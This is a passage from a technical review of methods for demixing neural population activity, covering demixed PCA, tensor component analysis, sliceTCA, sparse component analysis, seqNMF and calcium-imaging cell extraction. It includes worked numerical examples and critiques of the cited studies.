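Two other problems are easier to miss because the output looks fine. The first is that an interaction component may reflect an ordinary variable. In the odour task, a rat got water when its decision matched the odour. If odour (s) and decision (d) are both coded as ±1, reward is the product s·d, so dPCA labels it an interaction. Had the analyst labelled the trials by odour and reward instead, reward would have had its own components and the decision would have become the interaction. In the location-matching task, the first location and the match label together determine where the second square appeared, so the large interaction components there were, in the researchers' words, "stimulus components in disguise". A strong interaction is therefore not enough to show that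 a population combines two variables in some special way.

The other concerns the number of components. Suppose all neurons carry the same signal z(t) with loadings aᵢ, but neuron i is early by a small time τᵢ. Its rate is then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

and a second component appears whose time course is the derivative of the first. Such shifts are hard to avoid when the neurons come from different sessions, because animals do not respond at exactly the same moment each time. The second and third decision components in the vibration data look like the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and Kobak and colleagues consider them likely artefacts. Three decision components may thus reflect one decision signal with imperfect timing.

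### Recent uses

The method remains common, and two recent studies show how much its results depend on which variables the experimenter labels. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, used the task as a label. Two macaques performed three tasks in each session. Two of the tasks required attention to a location, and the third required an eye movement to a remembered location. During the delay, position accounted for 52% of the variance in the frontal eye field, task for 26% and their interaction for 20%. Only 2% was condition-independent, probably because the analysis covered half a second of steady waiting instead of a whole trial.

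Mouille and colleagues report that task identity occupied two dimensions. One component separated the memory task from the attention tasks, and another separated the attention tasks from each other. However, the averages of three tasks always lie in a plane, so task identity could occupy at most two dimensions at any one moment. The researchers also take the 88° angle between the components as a sign that the two carry independent information, although unrelated loadings would produce such an angle too. The geometry doesn't force the memory task to be the one separated from the other two, but the monkeys always did it last, so task order could explain the separation. The researchers showed that the leading component did not distinguish the first task of a session from the second, and they found no sign of unstable recordings. Neither check fully excludes a slow change in the animal, such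 as fatigue, that sets the last task apart.

Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, trained rats to run along a two-metre track between water wells. One goal well changed in the second of three blocks of trials and changed back in the third. The analysis used position on the track in place of time, with position and block as the labels. In the hippocampus, a structure that supports memory and navigation, two position components explained 40% of the variance and one block component explained 5%. Activity along the block axis differed more between blocks with different goals than between the two blocks with the same goal.

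That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers pooled the two same-goal blocks and fitted the axis to separate them from the middle one. A classifier tested on held-out data without dPCA supports the finding better. The most persuasive evidence comes from silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus. In four rats, this reduced the extra separation between different-goal blocks from 2.81 to 1.64 units, while the error in reading position from the position components stayed at about 23 cm. The fitting procedure was the same with and without silencing, so its bias cannot easily explain the drop. Measures of fit or demixing cannot show that two components respond differently to the same intervention, as they did here. The rats performed the task equally well with and without silencing, so what they use the block signal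 for remains unknown.

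## How does tensor component analysis separate neurons, time and trials?

Unlike targeted regression and demixed PCA, tensor component analysis (TCA) needs no labels. It separates signals by how their strengths vary from trial to trial, so it can also follow slow changes during a session, such as learning or fatigue. The method, which mathematicians call the canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, existed long before it was applied to neurons. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales*, Williams, Kim and colleagues (2018) argued for using it in neuroscience, with data from artificial networks, mouse prefrontal cortex and monkey motor cortex.

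### The model and a small example

Write x(n, t, k) for the activity of neuron n at time t in trial k. TCA approximates it by a sum over R components:

x(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ w(n, r) · b(t, r) · a(k, r)

Component r has a loading w on each neuron, a time course b within the trial and a strength a on each trial. Its strengths across all trials make up its trial factor.

We can think of a component as an input that reaches the population through fixed connections. Its time course is the same on every trial, and only its gain changes. A sensory input might fit this description if it kept the same time course but weakened as the animal got used to the stimulus.

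Take the two-neuron example again, where the stimulus has loadings (1, 1) and the decision has loadings (1, −1). Suppose there are two time points and two trials. The stimulus signal is present at both time points, so b = (1, 1), and it triples from the first trial to the second, so a = (1, 3). The decision signal appears only at the later time point, so b = (0, 1), and it halves, so a = (2, 1). Adding the two components gives a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor:

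| | Trial 1, early | Trial 1, late | Trial 2, early | Trial 2, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

How could an analyst who has only these eight numbers get the loadings back? Let X₁ and X₂ be the neuron-by-time tables for the two trials. The matrix M that turns the first into the second, X₂ = MX₁, is

M = X₂X₁⁻¹ = [1.75, 1.25; 1.25, 1.75]

with the semicolon separating its rows. Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5). These are the only two directions that M stretches or shrinks without turning them, so they have to be the loadings, and 3 and 0.5 are the factors by which the two signals changed. If both signals had doubled instead, M would have doubled every direction alike, and the second trial would have told us nothing about the loadings. Kruskal's theorem gives conditions for uniqueness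 with more components.

PCA does not find these loadings. If we place the two trials end to end and subtract each neuron's mean, the first principal axis lies 29° away from the stimulus loadings. Averaging the trials doesn't recover the loadings either, because it leaves a single neuron-by-time table, and we can factorize that table in infinitely many ways.

### What the model saves

TCA also needs far fewer numbers than PCA on single trials. *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis* (Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic, 2024) analyses motor cortex recordings with N = 182 neurons, T = 150 time points and K = 511 trials. The trials belong to 24 conditions, since the monkey reached for 12 targets with and without barriers. The counts for 12 components are as follows.

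| Model | Numbers per component | Total for 12 components |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on the average of all trials | N + T | 3,984 |
| PCA on the averages for 24 conditions | N + 24T | 45,384 |
| PCA on all trials placed end to end | N + TK | 921,984 |
| TCA | N + T + K | 10,116 |

PCA on the concatenated trials lets each component have a different time course on every trial, and much of what it fits that way may be noise. TCA uses about a ninetieth as many parameters and still describes individual trials. This reduction is useful only if the signals keep the same time courses across trials.

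The tensor must also be complete, with every neuron recorded in every trial. Researchers therefore can't pool neurons from different days, as is common with dPCA, unless the third index stands for conditions instead of trials. Comparing animals also requires the same number of trials from each. *Dynamic overrepresentation of accumbal cues in food- and opioid-seeking rats* applied TCA to recordings from the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, while rats pressed a lever more times for each successive food pellet. The researchers had to limit the data to the first eight trials, the most that every rat had completed.

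### Fitting and choosing the number of components

The usual way to fit TCA is alternating least squares. If two of the three sets of vectors are fixed, finding the third is an ordinary regression.

1. Start with random loadings, time courses and trial factors.
2. Fix the time courses and trial factors. Multiplying them together gives one time-by-trial pattern per component. Regress each neuron's activity on these patterns and use the coefficients as its new loadings.
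3. Update the time courses in the same way with the other two sets fixed, then the trial factors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

No step can increase the error, but the procedure can get stuck in a poor solution, so analysts run it from many random starts. The components don't have to be perpendicular. They also aren't nested as they are in PCA, so going from five components to six can change all of the first five. Doubling a component's loadings and halving its time course doesn't change the fit, so analysts commonly scale the vectors to length one and record the overall size separately.

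Nonnegative TCA also requires that no entry be negative, which turns each regression into a nonnegative one. This suits firing rates, and it stops the fit from using two large components of opposite sign that nearly cancel. However, it also means a component can't lower a neuron's activity, whereas the decision does so in the small example.

To choose R, the number of components, an analyst can plot the error against R and look for the point where extra components stop helping much. Since the error on the fitted data keeps falling as components are added, it is better to hold out some entries of the tensor and predict them. If the data have been smoothed, those entries can't be scattered at random, because each one could be guessed from its neighbours in time. Pellegrino and colleagues held out whole blocks of time and discarded the edges of each block.

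The other plot shows the similarity between solutions from different starts. Pellegrino and colleagues matched the components of each solution to those of the best one and measured the angles between the matched vectors, with shuffled weights as a baseline. If similarity drops when a component is added, the data probably don't determine the larger model. High similarity shows that the fitting is reproducible, but if the model is wrong for the data, all the starts can lead to the same wrong answer.

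Preprocessing also affects the components. *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity* counted spikes in sliding 200 ms windows because they gave clearer components than 50 ms windows. The longer window is reasonable when there are few spikes, but it blurs events less than 200 ms apart.

### What TCA found in animals

Williams and colleagues first tested TCA on simulated neurons that received several inputs through fixed connections, with each input's gain varying across trials. TCA recovered the known connections, time courses and gains, whereas PCA and independent component analysis returned mixtures. TCA was expected to succeed because the simulation follows its equation, apart from the noise. The result shows that the fitting works and that the other two methods fail even in this favourable case.

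The mouse data were recorded in prefrontal cortex with calcium imaging, which measures neural activity through a fluorescent indicator. The mouse started each trial in the east or west arm of a four-armed maze and went to the north or south arm, where it might get a water reward. Some trial factors were high when the mouse started in a particular arm, while others varied with the arm it chose or whether it got the reward. The time courses fit this interpretation, since the start-related components were active early in the trial and the reward-related ones were active late.

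The fit did not use the labels, so the match with behaviour is better evidence than tuned components from dPCA, which is designed to find tuning. The match is still a correlation, however. With many components and several behavioural variables, some pairs will match by chance, and a component that follows reward could just as well reflect licking.

In the monkey experiment, the animal moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface, which converts recorded neural activity into cursor movement. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's movement, so the monkey had to learn to compensate. TCA found components whose strengths changed when the rotation began and as performance recovered. This setting is good for methods like TCA because the experimenters built the interface, so they can calculate how a given pattern of activity moves the cursor and don't have to rely on correlations alone.

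*Generalized Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decompositions with General Symmetry* (2026) also used recordings from a monkey motor learning task, but decomposed measures of which neurons were active together instead of the activity itself. The recordings covered 43 neurons and 88 trials, with four possible targets. In a model with six components, the trial factors clearly separated the targets, although the tensor contained no target labels.

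When the third index stands for conditions, TCA can handle much larger pooled data sets. *Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony* applied it to 6,445 average response profiles from the cerebellum, recorded at three stages of learning. Four components accounted for about half the variance. One peaked 200 ms after the cue, was strongest when the animal responded correctly, and grew with learning. Another peaked at 100 ms and was strongest when the animal responded to the wrong cue. The rest of the variance could be noise or structure that four fixed time courses can't describe.

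Even a stable component still needs an interpretation, and the same component can be interpreted in many ways. *Transforming Behavioral Neuroscience Discovery with In-Context Learning and AI-Enhanced Tensor Methods* (2026) reports how human experts and a vision-language model (an AI system that processes images and text) interpreted the same tensor components of mouse recordings. One component varied a lot and rose sharply towards the end of the trial. The expert suggested that the mouse had recognized a threatening environment, or that the absence of an expected shock acted as a reward. The model described the activity as noisy and possibly an artefact, and the decomposition alone can't show which interpretation is right.

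### When the time course or the loadings change

A TCA component must keep the same time course and neuron loadings on all trials, but brain signals may not. Reaction times vary, so a decision signal may come early on one trial and late on the next. Loadings may change as the animal learns, or drift without obvious cause. TCA can still fit such data, but it needs several fixed components to represent one changing signal.

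TCA handles sequences especially badly. Suppose 50 neurons fire one after another in brief bursts that don't overlap, and the whole sequence is stronger on some trials than on others. There is only one signal, but no two neurons share a time course, so an exact fit takes 50 components, all with the same trial factor. Components with identical trial factors can be mixed freely, like the two signals that both doubled in the small example, so TCA also loses the uniqueness that was the main reason to use it.

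Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, found that brain areas differ in which of two descriptions of their activity is simpler. They compared primary visual cortex (V1) with primary motor cortex (M1), using tensors indexed by neuron, condition and time. The first description rebuilds each neuron's responses as a weighted sum of a few condition-by-time patterns. The second rebuilds the population's response in each condition as a weighted sum of a few neuron-by-time patterns. The simpler description is the one that gives the smaller error with the same number of patterns.

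All three V1 data sets were simpler across neurons, and all four M1 data sets were simpler across conditions. In one V1 data set, recorded while an anaesthetised monkey was shown 25 short films, patterns shared across neurons described the responses 33% better than patterns shared across conditions. In an M1 data set with 72 kinds of reach, patterns shared across neurons did 68% worse. At any single moment, the responses form a matrix of neurons by conditions, and the two descriptions are equally good because a matrix has the same rank along its rows as along its columns. The difference therefore depends on how the responses change over time.

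Seely and colleagues explain it with two linear models. In the first, neurons respond to a few outside variables:

x(c, t) = Bu(c, t)

Here x is the activity of all neurons in condition c, u holds the outside variables and B holds the neurons' weights on them. With ten variables, every neuron is a weighted sum of the same ten patterns, however complicated the variables are. In the second model, the population drives itself:

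x(c, t + 1) = Ax(c, t)

In this case, the starting state determines the whole response. If the starting state for a reach is a weighted sum of a few standard states, its response is the same weighted sum of the responses those states produce. Each condition can then be described by a few weights, even when the activity passes through many dimensions over time.

The existing models of M1 divided the same way. Models based on tuning to outside variables were simpler across neurons, unlike the M1 data, while those with strong internal dynamics matched the data. Seely and colleagues conclude that only some existing models are compatible with M1. The conclusion is rightly limited to existing models, because outside variables could be simple across conditions, and neurons that merely followed them would then look the same as the M1 data.

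### Slice tensor component analysis

Slice tensor component analysis, or sliceTCA, lets both kinds of structure occur in the same data. Each component keeps one vector and replaces the other two by a matrix, called a slice:

x(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ w(n, r)·P(t, k, r) + Σᵣ b(t, r)·Q(n, k, r) + Σᵣ a(k, r)·S(n, t, r)

The components in the first sum have fixed neuron loadings but a time course that can change on every trial, as in PCA on concatenated trials. Those in the second have a fixed time course but loadings that can change on every trial. Those in the third are neuron-by-time patterns that change only in strength across trials, so a single component can represent the 50-neuron sequence. Pellegrino and colleagues call the three types neuron-slicing, time-slicing and trial-slicing components, respectively. A TCA component is the special case in which the slice is the product of two vectors.

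A test of sliceTCA used a simulated population that received two inputs. One had a fixed time course, but its connections changed as the animal learned. The other had fixed connections but fluctuated freely in time. SliceTCA found both inputs with two components, while PCA and TCA needed many more. As in TCA's own simulation, the data were designed to fit the method.

In a harder test using motor cortex data, Pellegrino and colleagues denoised the activity with various decompositions, then used linear regression to predict the monkey's hand velocity on held-out trials.

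- Nonnegative matrix factorization on concatenated trials, with 12 neuron-slicing components, made the predictions worse than those from the raw data.
- TCA with 12 components made them better.
- Twelve trial-slicing components did significantly better than TCA, which agrees with Seely and colleagues' finding that M1 is simplest across conditions.
- Adding one time-slicing component improved the predictions from the trial-slicing part slightly. They were then about as good as those from LFADS, a recurrent neural network that infers smooth activity from single trials, for straight reaches and better for curved ones.

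The trial-slicing model may improve decoding mostly by pulling each trial towards the average for its kind of reach, rather than by capturing single trials more accurately. It has 12 patterns for 24 kinds of reach, and averages over trials already matched the hand movements closely in these data. Ruling out this explanation would require predicting how a reach differs from other reaches to the same target.

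The time-slicing component was not useful for predicting velocity, but its activity before movement predicted the target's position, with an R² of 0.95 for straight reaches and 0.91 for curved ones. It peaked about 100 ms before the movement began and then dropped. In premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, its loadings were similar for similar reaches, but in M1 they were not. These results would be expected of a signal that prepares the movement. Nonnegative matrix factorization without the mixed slices did not recover this component.

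Pellegrino and colleagues also report that sliceTCA needs fewer components than TCA. In recordings from mouse cerebellum and premotor cortex, six sliceTCA components did as well as 18 TCA components. But counting components is misleading, because each sliceTCA component includes a whole slice and so has far more parameters than a TCA component. In the monkey data, the 13-component sliceTCA model has 426,884 parameters, enough for about 500 TCA components. Performance on held-out data is a fairer comparison, and the gain in decoding is stronger evidence for sliceTCA than the smaller number of components.

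The extra freedom also brings back the ambiguity that TCA removed. Components of the same slice type can be mixed with one another, as in PCA, and activity can also move between types. For example, adding w(n)·b(t)·z(k) to a time-slicing component and subtracting it from a neuron-slicing one leaves the total unchanged for any z. Pellegrino and colleagues fix this with two further criteria. They first minimize the summed squares of the three parts, then make the components within each type perpendicular and order them by variance. These are conventions like those of PCA, and they don't show that the chosen solution matches the sources. The procedure also doesn't work with the nonnegativity constraint used in the motor cortex analysis. Uniqueness is therefore not guaranteed in that analysis, and the case for the preparatory component rests on its timing and its relation to the target.

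Like dPCA, TCA and sliceTCA need a time axis that matches across the data, so all trials must have the same length. Researchers can stretch or compress trials, which assumes that the signals speed up and slow down with the behaviour, or trim them, which assumes that the signals' speed doesn't depend on the behaviour. Pellegrino and colleagues warn that sliceTCA may not suit data in which only some signals change speed with the behaviour. *Multi-Integration of Labels across Categories for Component Identification (MILCCI)* (2026) criticizes sliceTCA for forcing the data into a tensor and ignoring labels. The generalized multilinear model, which *The geometry of cognition* describes as an extension of TCA's logic, uses labels by combining regression on task and behavioural variables with a tensor factorization.

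## What can sparsity in time separate without labels?

Sparse component analysis (SCA) also works without labels, but it doesn't need a third data index. It starts from the table of time points by neurons and chooses a rotation by favouring components that are inactive most of the time. Zimnik and colleagues designed it for processes that can occur at different times. For example, a monkey prepares a reach before making it, although most motor cortex neurons are active in both periods.

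### The cost function

SCA reads the components out of the activity with a matrix U, so Z = XU, and reconstructs the activity from them with the loadings V. It looks for the U and V that minimize

‖W(X − XUV)‖² + λₛ‖XU‖₁ + λₒ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, in which W gives less weight to time points when the population is more active. Without W, the fit would favour movement, when firing rates are high, over preparation. The second term is the L1 norm of the components, the sum of the absolute values of their activity. The third term grows as the loadings of different components become less orthogonal.

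SCA also fixes the length of each component's loadings at one. Otherwise it could lower the L1 norm without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the components and enlarging the loadings. It doesn't force the loadings to be perpendicular, because a version with that constraint took longer to fit and occasionally gave more mixed components.

### When the sparsest axes are the true ones

Suppose two sources have perpendicular loadings and are never active at the same time. While only the first is active, the components have the values (1, 0), with an L1 norm of 1. Rotating the axes by 45° changes the values to (0.71, 0.71), with an L1 norm of about 1.41. Any other rotation also raises the norm, unless it only swaps the components or flips their signs, because the two short sides of a right triangle are together longer than the hypotenuse. The same is true while only the second source is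 active. Since rotation doesn't change the fit, the L1 penalty selects the true axes.

When both sources are active, the comparison reverses. The true axes give (1, 1), with a norm of 2, and the rotated ones give (√2, 0), with a norm of √2. The result therefore depends on how much the sources overlap. For two pulses of height 1 and duration T that overlap for a time τ, the totals are

true axes: 2T

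rotated axes: 2√2(T − τ) + √2τ

The two values are equal when τ = (2 − √2)T, about 0.586T. With 100 ms pulses, an overlap of 50 ms gives 200 for the true axes and 212 for the rotated ones, so SCA returns the true axes. An overlap of 80 ms gives 200 and 170, so SCA instead returns one component for what the sources share and another for their difference. The limit moves somewhat if the pulses differ in height or duration.

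Separability depends on overlap across the whole data set, so two processes that coincide in some conditions can still be separable if they occur alone in others. Zimnik and colleagues consider the limit acceptable because it is unclear whether processes that nearly always occur together should count as separate. An experimenter who thinks they are separate has to design a task in which they occur at different times.

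Two components that both serve preparation overlap almost completely in time, so SCA's choice of axes between them probably means little. The findings from monkeys are therefore more secure for groups of components than for individual ones.

### Comparison with other unsupervised methods

Zimnik and colleagues simulated 50 neurons as random mixtures of two sources with perpendicular loadings, plus noise. In one simulation, the first source always started before the second, but their durations varied. In the other, each source was sometimes active alone and sometimes with the other. SCA recovered the sources in both simulations, but PCA did not. Independent component analysis (ICA) and nonnegative matrix factorization did not recover them consistently, even though the loadings were made positive to suit the nonnegative method. The simulated sources meet both of SCA's assumptions, so the result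 shows how SCA performs when those assumptions hold.

The differences were smaller in recordings from reaching monkeys. The researchers scored each component from 0 to 2 for how strongly its activity was concentrated in one period of the trial. SCA and nonnegative factorization both scored 1.30, and ICA scored 1.05. PCA followed by varimax, a rotation that concentrates the activity at each moment in a few components, scored 1.12. Nonnegative factorization captured much less variance, because one of its components can't rise for leftward reaches and fall for rightward ones. All the methods that separated the processes fairly well favour sparse activity in some way, so sparsity seems to matter more than SCA's exact formula.

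### Known components found without labels

In the reaching task, two monkeys waited for a cue, reached to one of eight targets, held the position and then returned at their own pace. Zimnik and colleagues subtracted the average over directions from each neuron's response, removing the condition-independent activity, and fit SCA with eight components. More than 60% of each component's variance across directions fell within a single period, either preparation, execution or holding a posture. Earlier studies had separated preparation from execution by dividing the trial at known times, but SCA was not given those times.

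SCA matched the reference components for the three processes with an average R² of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for PCA. This comparison favours SCA somewhat, because the reference method, like SCA, looks for perpendicular directions that capture activity at different times. The agreement is still informative, because SCA was not given the number of periods or their start times.

SCA also recovered a separation between left-arm and right-arm signals that two earlier studies had reported. Monkeys turned hand pedals with the left arm, the right arm or both. Most neurons were active when either arm moved, but SCA found left-arm components that were nearly inactive when only the right arm moved, and vice versa. Both sets of components were active when the monkey used both arms.

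The roundworm *C. elegans* allows a more independent check because other experiments have established what many of its neurons do. Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA separately to eight males, each with about 50 identified neurons recorded during a single bout of mating. The components active during turning loaded heavily on PVV, a neuron known to drive turning, and those active during copulation loaded on three neurons with known roles in copulation. The average correlation between a component and its best-matching behaviour was 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for PCA.

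The loadings also carried over between animals. Applying the loadings most closely related to behaviour in one worm to another worm's activity gave signals that correlated with the second worm's behaviour at 0.48, compared with 0.39 for PCA. These are modest gains, and the worm's neurons are specialized enough that there is less to demix than in cortex. SCA also separated stimulus, decision and timing signals in an artificial network trained on 15 tasks.

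### New components and how the researchers checked them

The posture components were partly new. Another group had recently found posture signals in motor cortex when experimenters set the monkey's starting position, whereas the SCA components followed the hand's position across the monkey's own reaches. Their activity stayed high while the monkey held the target and fell back to baseline after the return, as expected of a posture signal. Results from a second monkey were similar. It is still unclear whether the components reflect feedback from the arm, commands to the muscles or an internal representation of location.

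A clearer discovery came from monkeys that turned a pedal with one arm for between half a cycle and seven cycles. SCA found components for preparation, steady movement and posture, and also "stopping" components, which were active for about 500 ms before the movement ended. The stopping components depended on the direction of cycling and the final position of the hand, the two things that most affected the muscles at the end. For example, one was active only when forward cycling ended at the bottom, however many cycles had come before. A second monkey also had stopping components. The results for the final cycle agreed with those from an alignment index, which does not use SCA and is 1 when two periods of activity occupy the same dimensions. It is unknown whether the stopping components prepare the stop or carry it out. An experiment could test this by cueing the final position before an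 unpredictable signal to stop.

In one of the monkeys with two pedals, which sped up towards the end of each trial, a single component correlated with cycling speed at 0.92. This is the best-tested of the new components. To check whether there was only one speed signal, the researchers used regression to find a speed axis in one condition, and it worked nearly as well in the others, which supports a single shared axis. SCA also found a few components that were active only when both arms moved, but these lack a comparable test of their function.

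The evidence that the brain reuses components is mixed. In Northwestern Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity*, senior author Joshua Glaser says that the outward and return reaches use the same underlying mechanism. With eight components, one monkey's execution components were active in both reaches. With 24, the two reaches shared only some of that monkey's components, and the second monkey's tended to be active in one reach or the other. The alignment index between the two reaches was 0.43 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, compared with about 0.1 between preparation and execution, so the reaches share some dimensions but far from all.

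### Can SCA invent separable components?

Rotating SCA's components can make them sparser without changing the reconstruction error. Zimnik and colleagues overlook this when they argue that SCA is unlikely to find separable components that aren't in the data. They reason that if the data have no sparse description, making the components sparser would raise the reconstruction error by more than it lowered the sparsity penalty.

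The two overlapping pulses are a counterexample. When they overlap by 80 ms, the difference component is zero during the overlap and nonzero only for the 20 ms before and after it. It looks like a brief signal that marks the start and end of a longer one, but no such source exists. It raises neither the reconstruction error nor the orthogonality penalty.

The tests on data are more convincing than the argument. Preparatory activity stays roughly constant during the delay, so SCA should not split it into early and late components. When run on the delay alone, SCA produced components that were no more concentrated in one part of the delay than PCA's (p = 0.68). This is an easy test, though, because steady activity has little structure in time to split.

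A harder test used an artificial network that produces muscle activity through oscillations. SCA could have split each oscillation into a series of brief components, but it correctly returned components that rose and fell repeatedly. In the cycling data, it also didn't create a separate component for each middle cycle. It didn't create separate components for cycling that started at the top and cycling that started at the bottom either, where the alignment index was 0.85.

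Most of this protection depends on the orthogonality penalty. Without the penalty, SCA with too many components represented the outward and return reaches with largely separate sets of components, even though the reaches share dimensions. ICA, which has no such penalty, did the same. With 50 components, the two reaches shared 52% of execution components in SCA, 30% in nonnegative factorization and 4% in ICA. A component counted as shared if the reach with less variance had at least half as much as the other.

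These checks support only the claim that SCA, at its default orthogonality setting, rarely splits activity that stays in the same dimensions. If a single process moves through several dimensions in turn, SCA can return a series of brief components, and a low alignment index between early and late activity would seem to confirm that they are separate. Zimnik and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing their results with surrogate data that had the same smoothness and correlations but no distinct processes. They warn that SCA's divisions aren't necessarily the right ones for understanding the computation.

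### Finding repeated sequences

An SCA component has fixed loadings, so its neurons change their activity together. A sequence in which neurons fire one after another needs many such components, as it does in TCA. Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience*, present seqNMF, which represents the whole sequence as one component:

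x(n, t) ≈ Σₖ Σ_ℓ w(n, ℓ, k) · h(k, t − ℓ)

Here w is a short pattern of neurons by time lags, and h gives when and how strongly the pattern occurs. Both are nonnegative, so this is a convolutional form of nonnegative factorization. It doesn't require the pattern's start time to be known in advance.

If the analyst asks for too many components, the basic method divides one sequence among several. Two components may both describe the same occurrence, describe its first and second halves, or describe different occurrences of the same sequence. seqNMF discourages all three with one penalty. It first measures how well pattern j matches the data at each time:

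oⱼ(t) = Σₙ Σ_ℓ w(n, ℓ, j) · x(n, t + ℓ)

It then adds to the cost

λ Σⱼ≠ₖ Σₜ oⱼ(t) · h̄(k, t)

where h̄ is h summed over neighbouring times, within one pattern length. A component therefore incurs a cost for being active when another component's pattern also matches the data. Duplicates that describe different occurrences don't escape, because each one's pattern matches the data at the other's times as well.

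If the penalty strength λ is too small, the duplicates remain, and if it is too large, only one component survives. In simulations, a good λ was usually two to five times the value at which the reconstruction error and the penalty balance.

Mackevicius and colleagues test each component's significance on held-out data. A real sequence matches the data very well at a few moments and poorly at most others, so the distribution of its match over time is strongly skewed. They compare this skew with that of null patterns, made by shifting each neuron's time course by a different random amount. A component passes if its skew exceeds nearly all of the null values, and the threshold is stricter when there are more components.

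Passing the test shows that the relative timing of the neurons recurs in new data, but not that the components are distinct. In simulations with up to ten true sequences, all 20 components passed without the penalty. With it, the number that passed closely matched the number of true sequences. A group of neurons that fire simultaneously should also pass, because the random shifts destroy their synchrony. The researchers therefore score sequential structure separately, by how much the fit worsens when they shuffle the time points.

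seqNMF recovered sequences in hippocampal recordings from two rats without using the rats' positions or the timing of trials. Earlier work had found these sequences by averaging trials. The rats ran on a wheel between left and right turns in a maze. One rat had a single sequence while running on the wheel. The other had different sequences before left and right turns, plus a third as it ran up the stem of the maze.

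seqNMF's new result came from a songbird raised without a tutor, whose song was too variable for researchers to align the recordings reliably. The method usually found three sequences among 75 neurons in a brain region that controls song. A short sequence sometimes occurred alone and sometimes together with a longer one, and syllables lasted longer when both occurred. Normal adult birds rarely show such overlap.

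Even here, different factorizations can describe the same data. When one group of neurons sometimes fires alone and sometimes with a second group, a factorization can assign one component to each group or one to each kind of event. Mackevicius and colleagues let the analyst choose by penalizing either overlap between the patterns, which favours groups, or overlap between the times they occur, which favours events. They recommend the first penalty for sorting neurons into groups and the second for relating activity to behaviour.

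## How are single neurons extracted from calcium imaging movies?

Demixing methods are sometimes applied to recordings that were themselves produced by demixing. In calcium imaging, the fluorescent indicator in a neuron glows more brightly when the cell's calcium level rises, as it does after a spike. The microscope records a movie, and an algorithm extracts one activity trace per neuron from it. The sources are physical objects with a position, a size and a shape, so researchers know far more about them in advance than about a decision signal or a posture signal.

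A pixel often contains light from more than one cell, because the image flattens a slab of tissue into a plane and cells at different depths can overlap. Neuropil, the tangle of thin axons and dendrites between the cell bodies, adds background fluorescence, and the measurement adds noise. The indicator is also slow, so the fluorescence jumps after a spike and then fades gradually. The algorithm has to find the cells, separate their light and infer spikes from the fluorescence, a step called deconvolution.

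*maskNMF* divides the existing tools into two classes. Segmentation methods assign each pixel to at most one neuron and average the pixels in each neuron's region. Matrix factorization methods allow several neurons to contribute to the same pixel.

### Two cells in three pixels

Suppose cell 1 covers pixels 1 and 2, and cell 2 covers pixels 2 and 3. After a spike, a cell's fluorescence halves each frame. Cell 1 fires in frame 1 with a brightness of 8, and cell 2 fires in frame 3 with a brightness of 4.

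| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 (true) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell 2 (true) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Pixel 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Pixel 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Averaging pixels 2 and 3 to estimate cell 2's activity gives 4, 2, 5, 2.5. Subtracting half of the previous frame's value from each frame gives spikes of 4, 0, 4, 0. This estimate assigns two equal spikes to cell 2, although the first was cell 1's. The averaged trace has the same shape as a trace from a single cell, so we can't spot the error by looking at it.

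Using only pixel 3 would avoid the contamination but throw away half of cell 2's light. If the analyst knows which pixels each cell covers, least squares can use all three. For cell 1, the estimate is

(2/3) · pixel 1 + (1/3) · pixel 2 − (1/3) · pixel 3

which returns 8, 4, 2, 1 exactly. If every pixel has independent noise of the same size, this estimate has two-thirds of the noise variance of pixel 1 alone. Shared pixels are therefore worth keeping, provided that the analyst has the right cell shapes.

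### PCA followed by ICA

*Automated analysis of cellular signals from large-scale calcium imaging data* (Mukamel, Nimmerjahn and Schnitzer, 2009) introduced a widely used method for finding the shapes and traces automatically. The method first runs PCA on the movie and drops the components that are mostly noise. The remaining components still mix cells, so it then uses ICA to rotate them until the images and time courses are as statistically independent as possible. A weight sets how much independence in time counts relative to independence in space.

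In the cerebellum of awake mice, this method gave simultaneous traces for more than 100 cells in some recordings. Mukamel and colleagues found groups of Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, that fired together more often when the mouse was moving. Although the method is based on independence, it could find these synchronous cells, probably because the spatial part of its criterion can keep them apart as long as they don't overlap. The review *Diving into the brain* lists both synchronized activity and shared pixels as limits of the method.

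If two cells each covered 1% of the image and had independent footprints, the footprints would share only 1% of their area. Two cells that share half their pixels are therefore far from spatially independent.

Overlap also makes it harder to separate the cells' traces over time. *Simultaneous Denoising, Deconvolution, and Demixing of Calcium Imaging Data* (Pnevmatikakis, Soudry and colleagues, 2016) argues that when cells overlap a lot, no linear filter gives independent outputs. This isn't true without noise, since the least-squares filter above then separates the two cells perfectly. With noise, however, the filters for the two cells weight the same pixels with opposite signs, and the noise in their outputs has a correlation of −0.5. The outputs of the correct filters then no longer look independent, so ICA can favor other filters. In the paper's simulations, ICA tended to return footprints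 that didn't overlap, giving some shared pixels to one cell and ignoring many of the others, including bright ones.

### Constrained nonnegative matrix factorization

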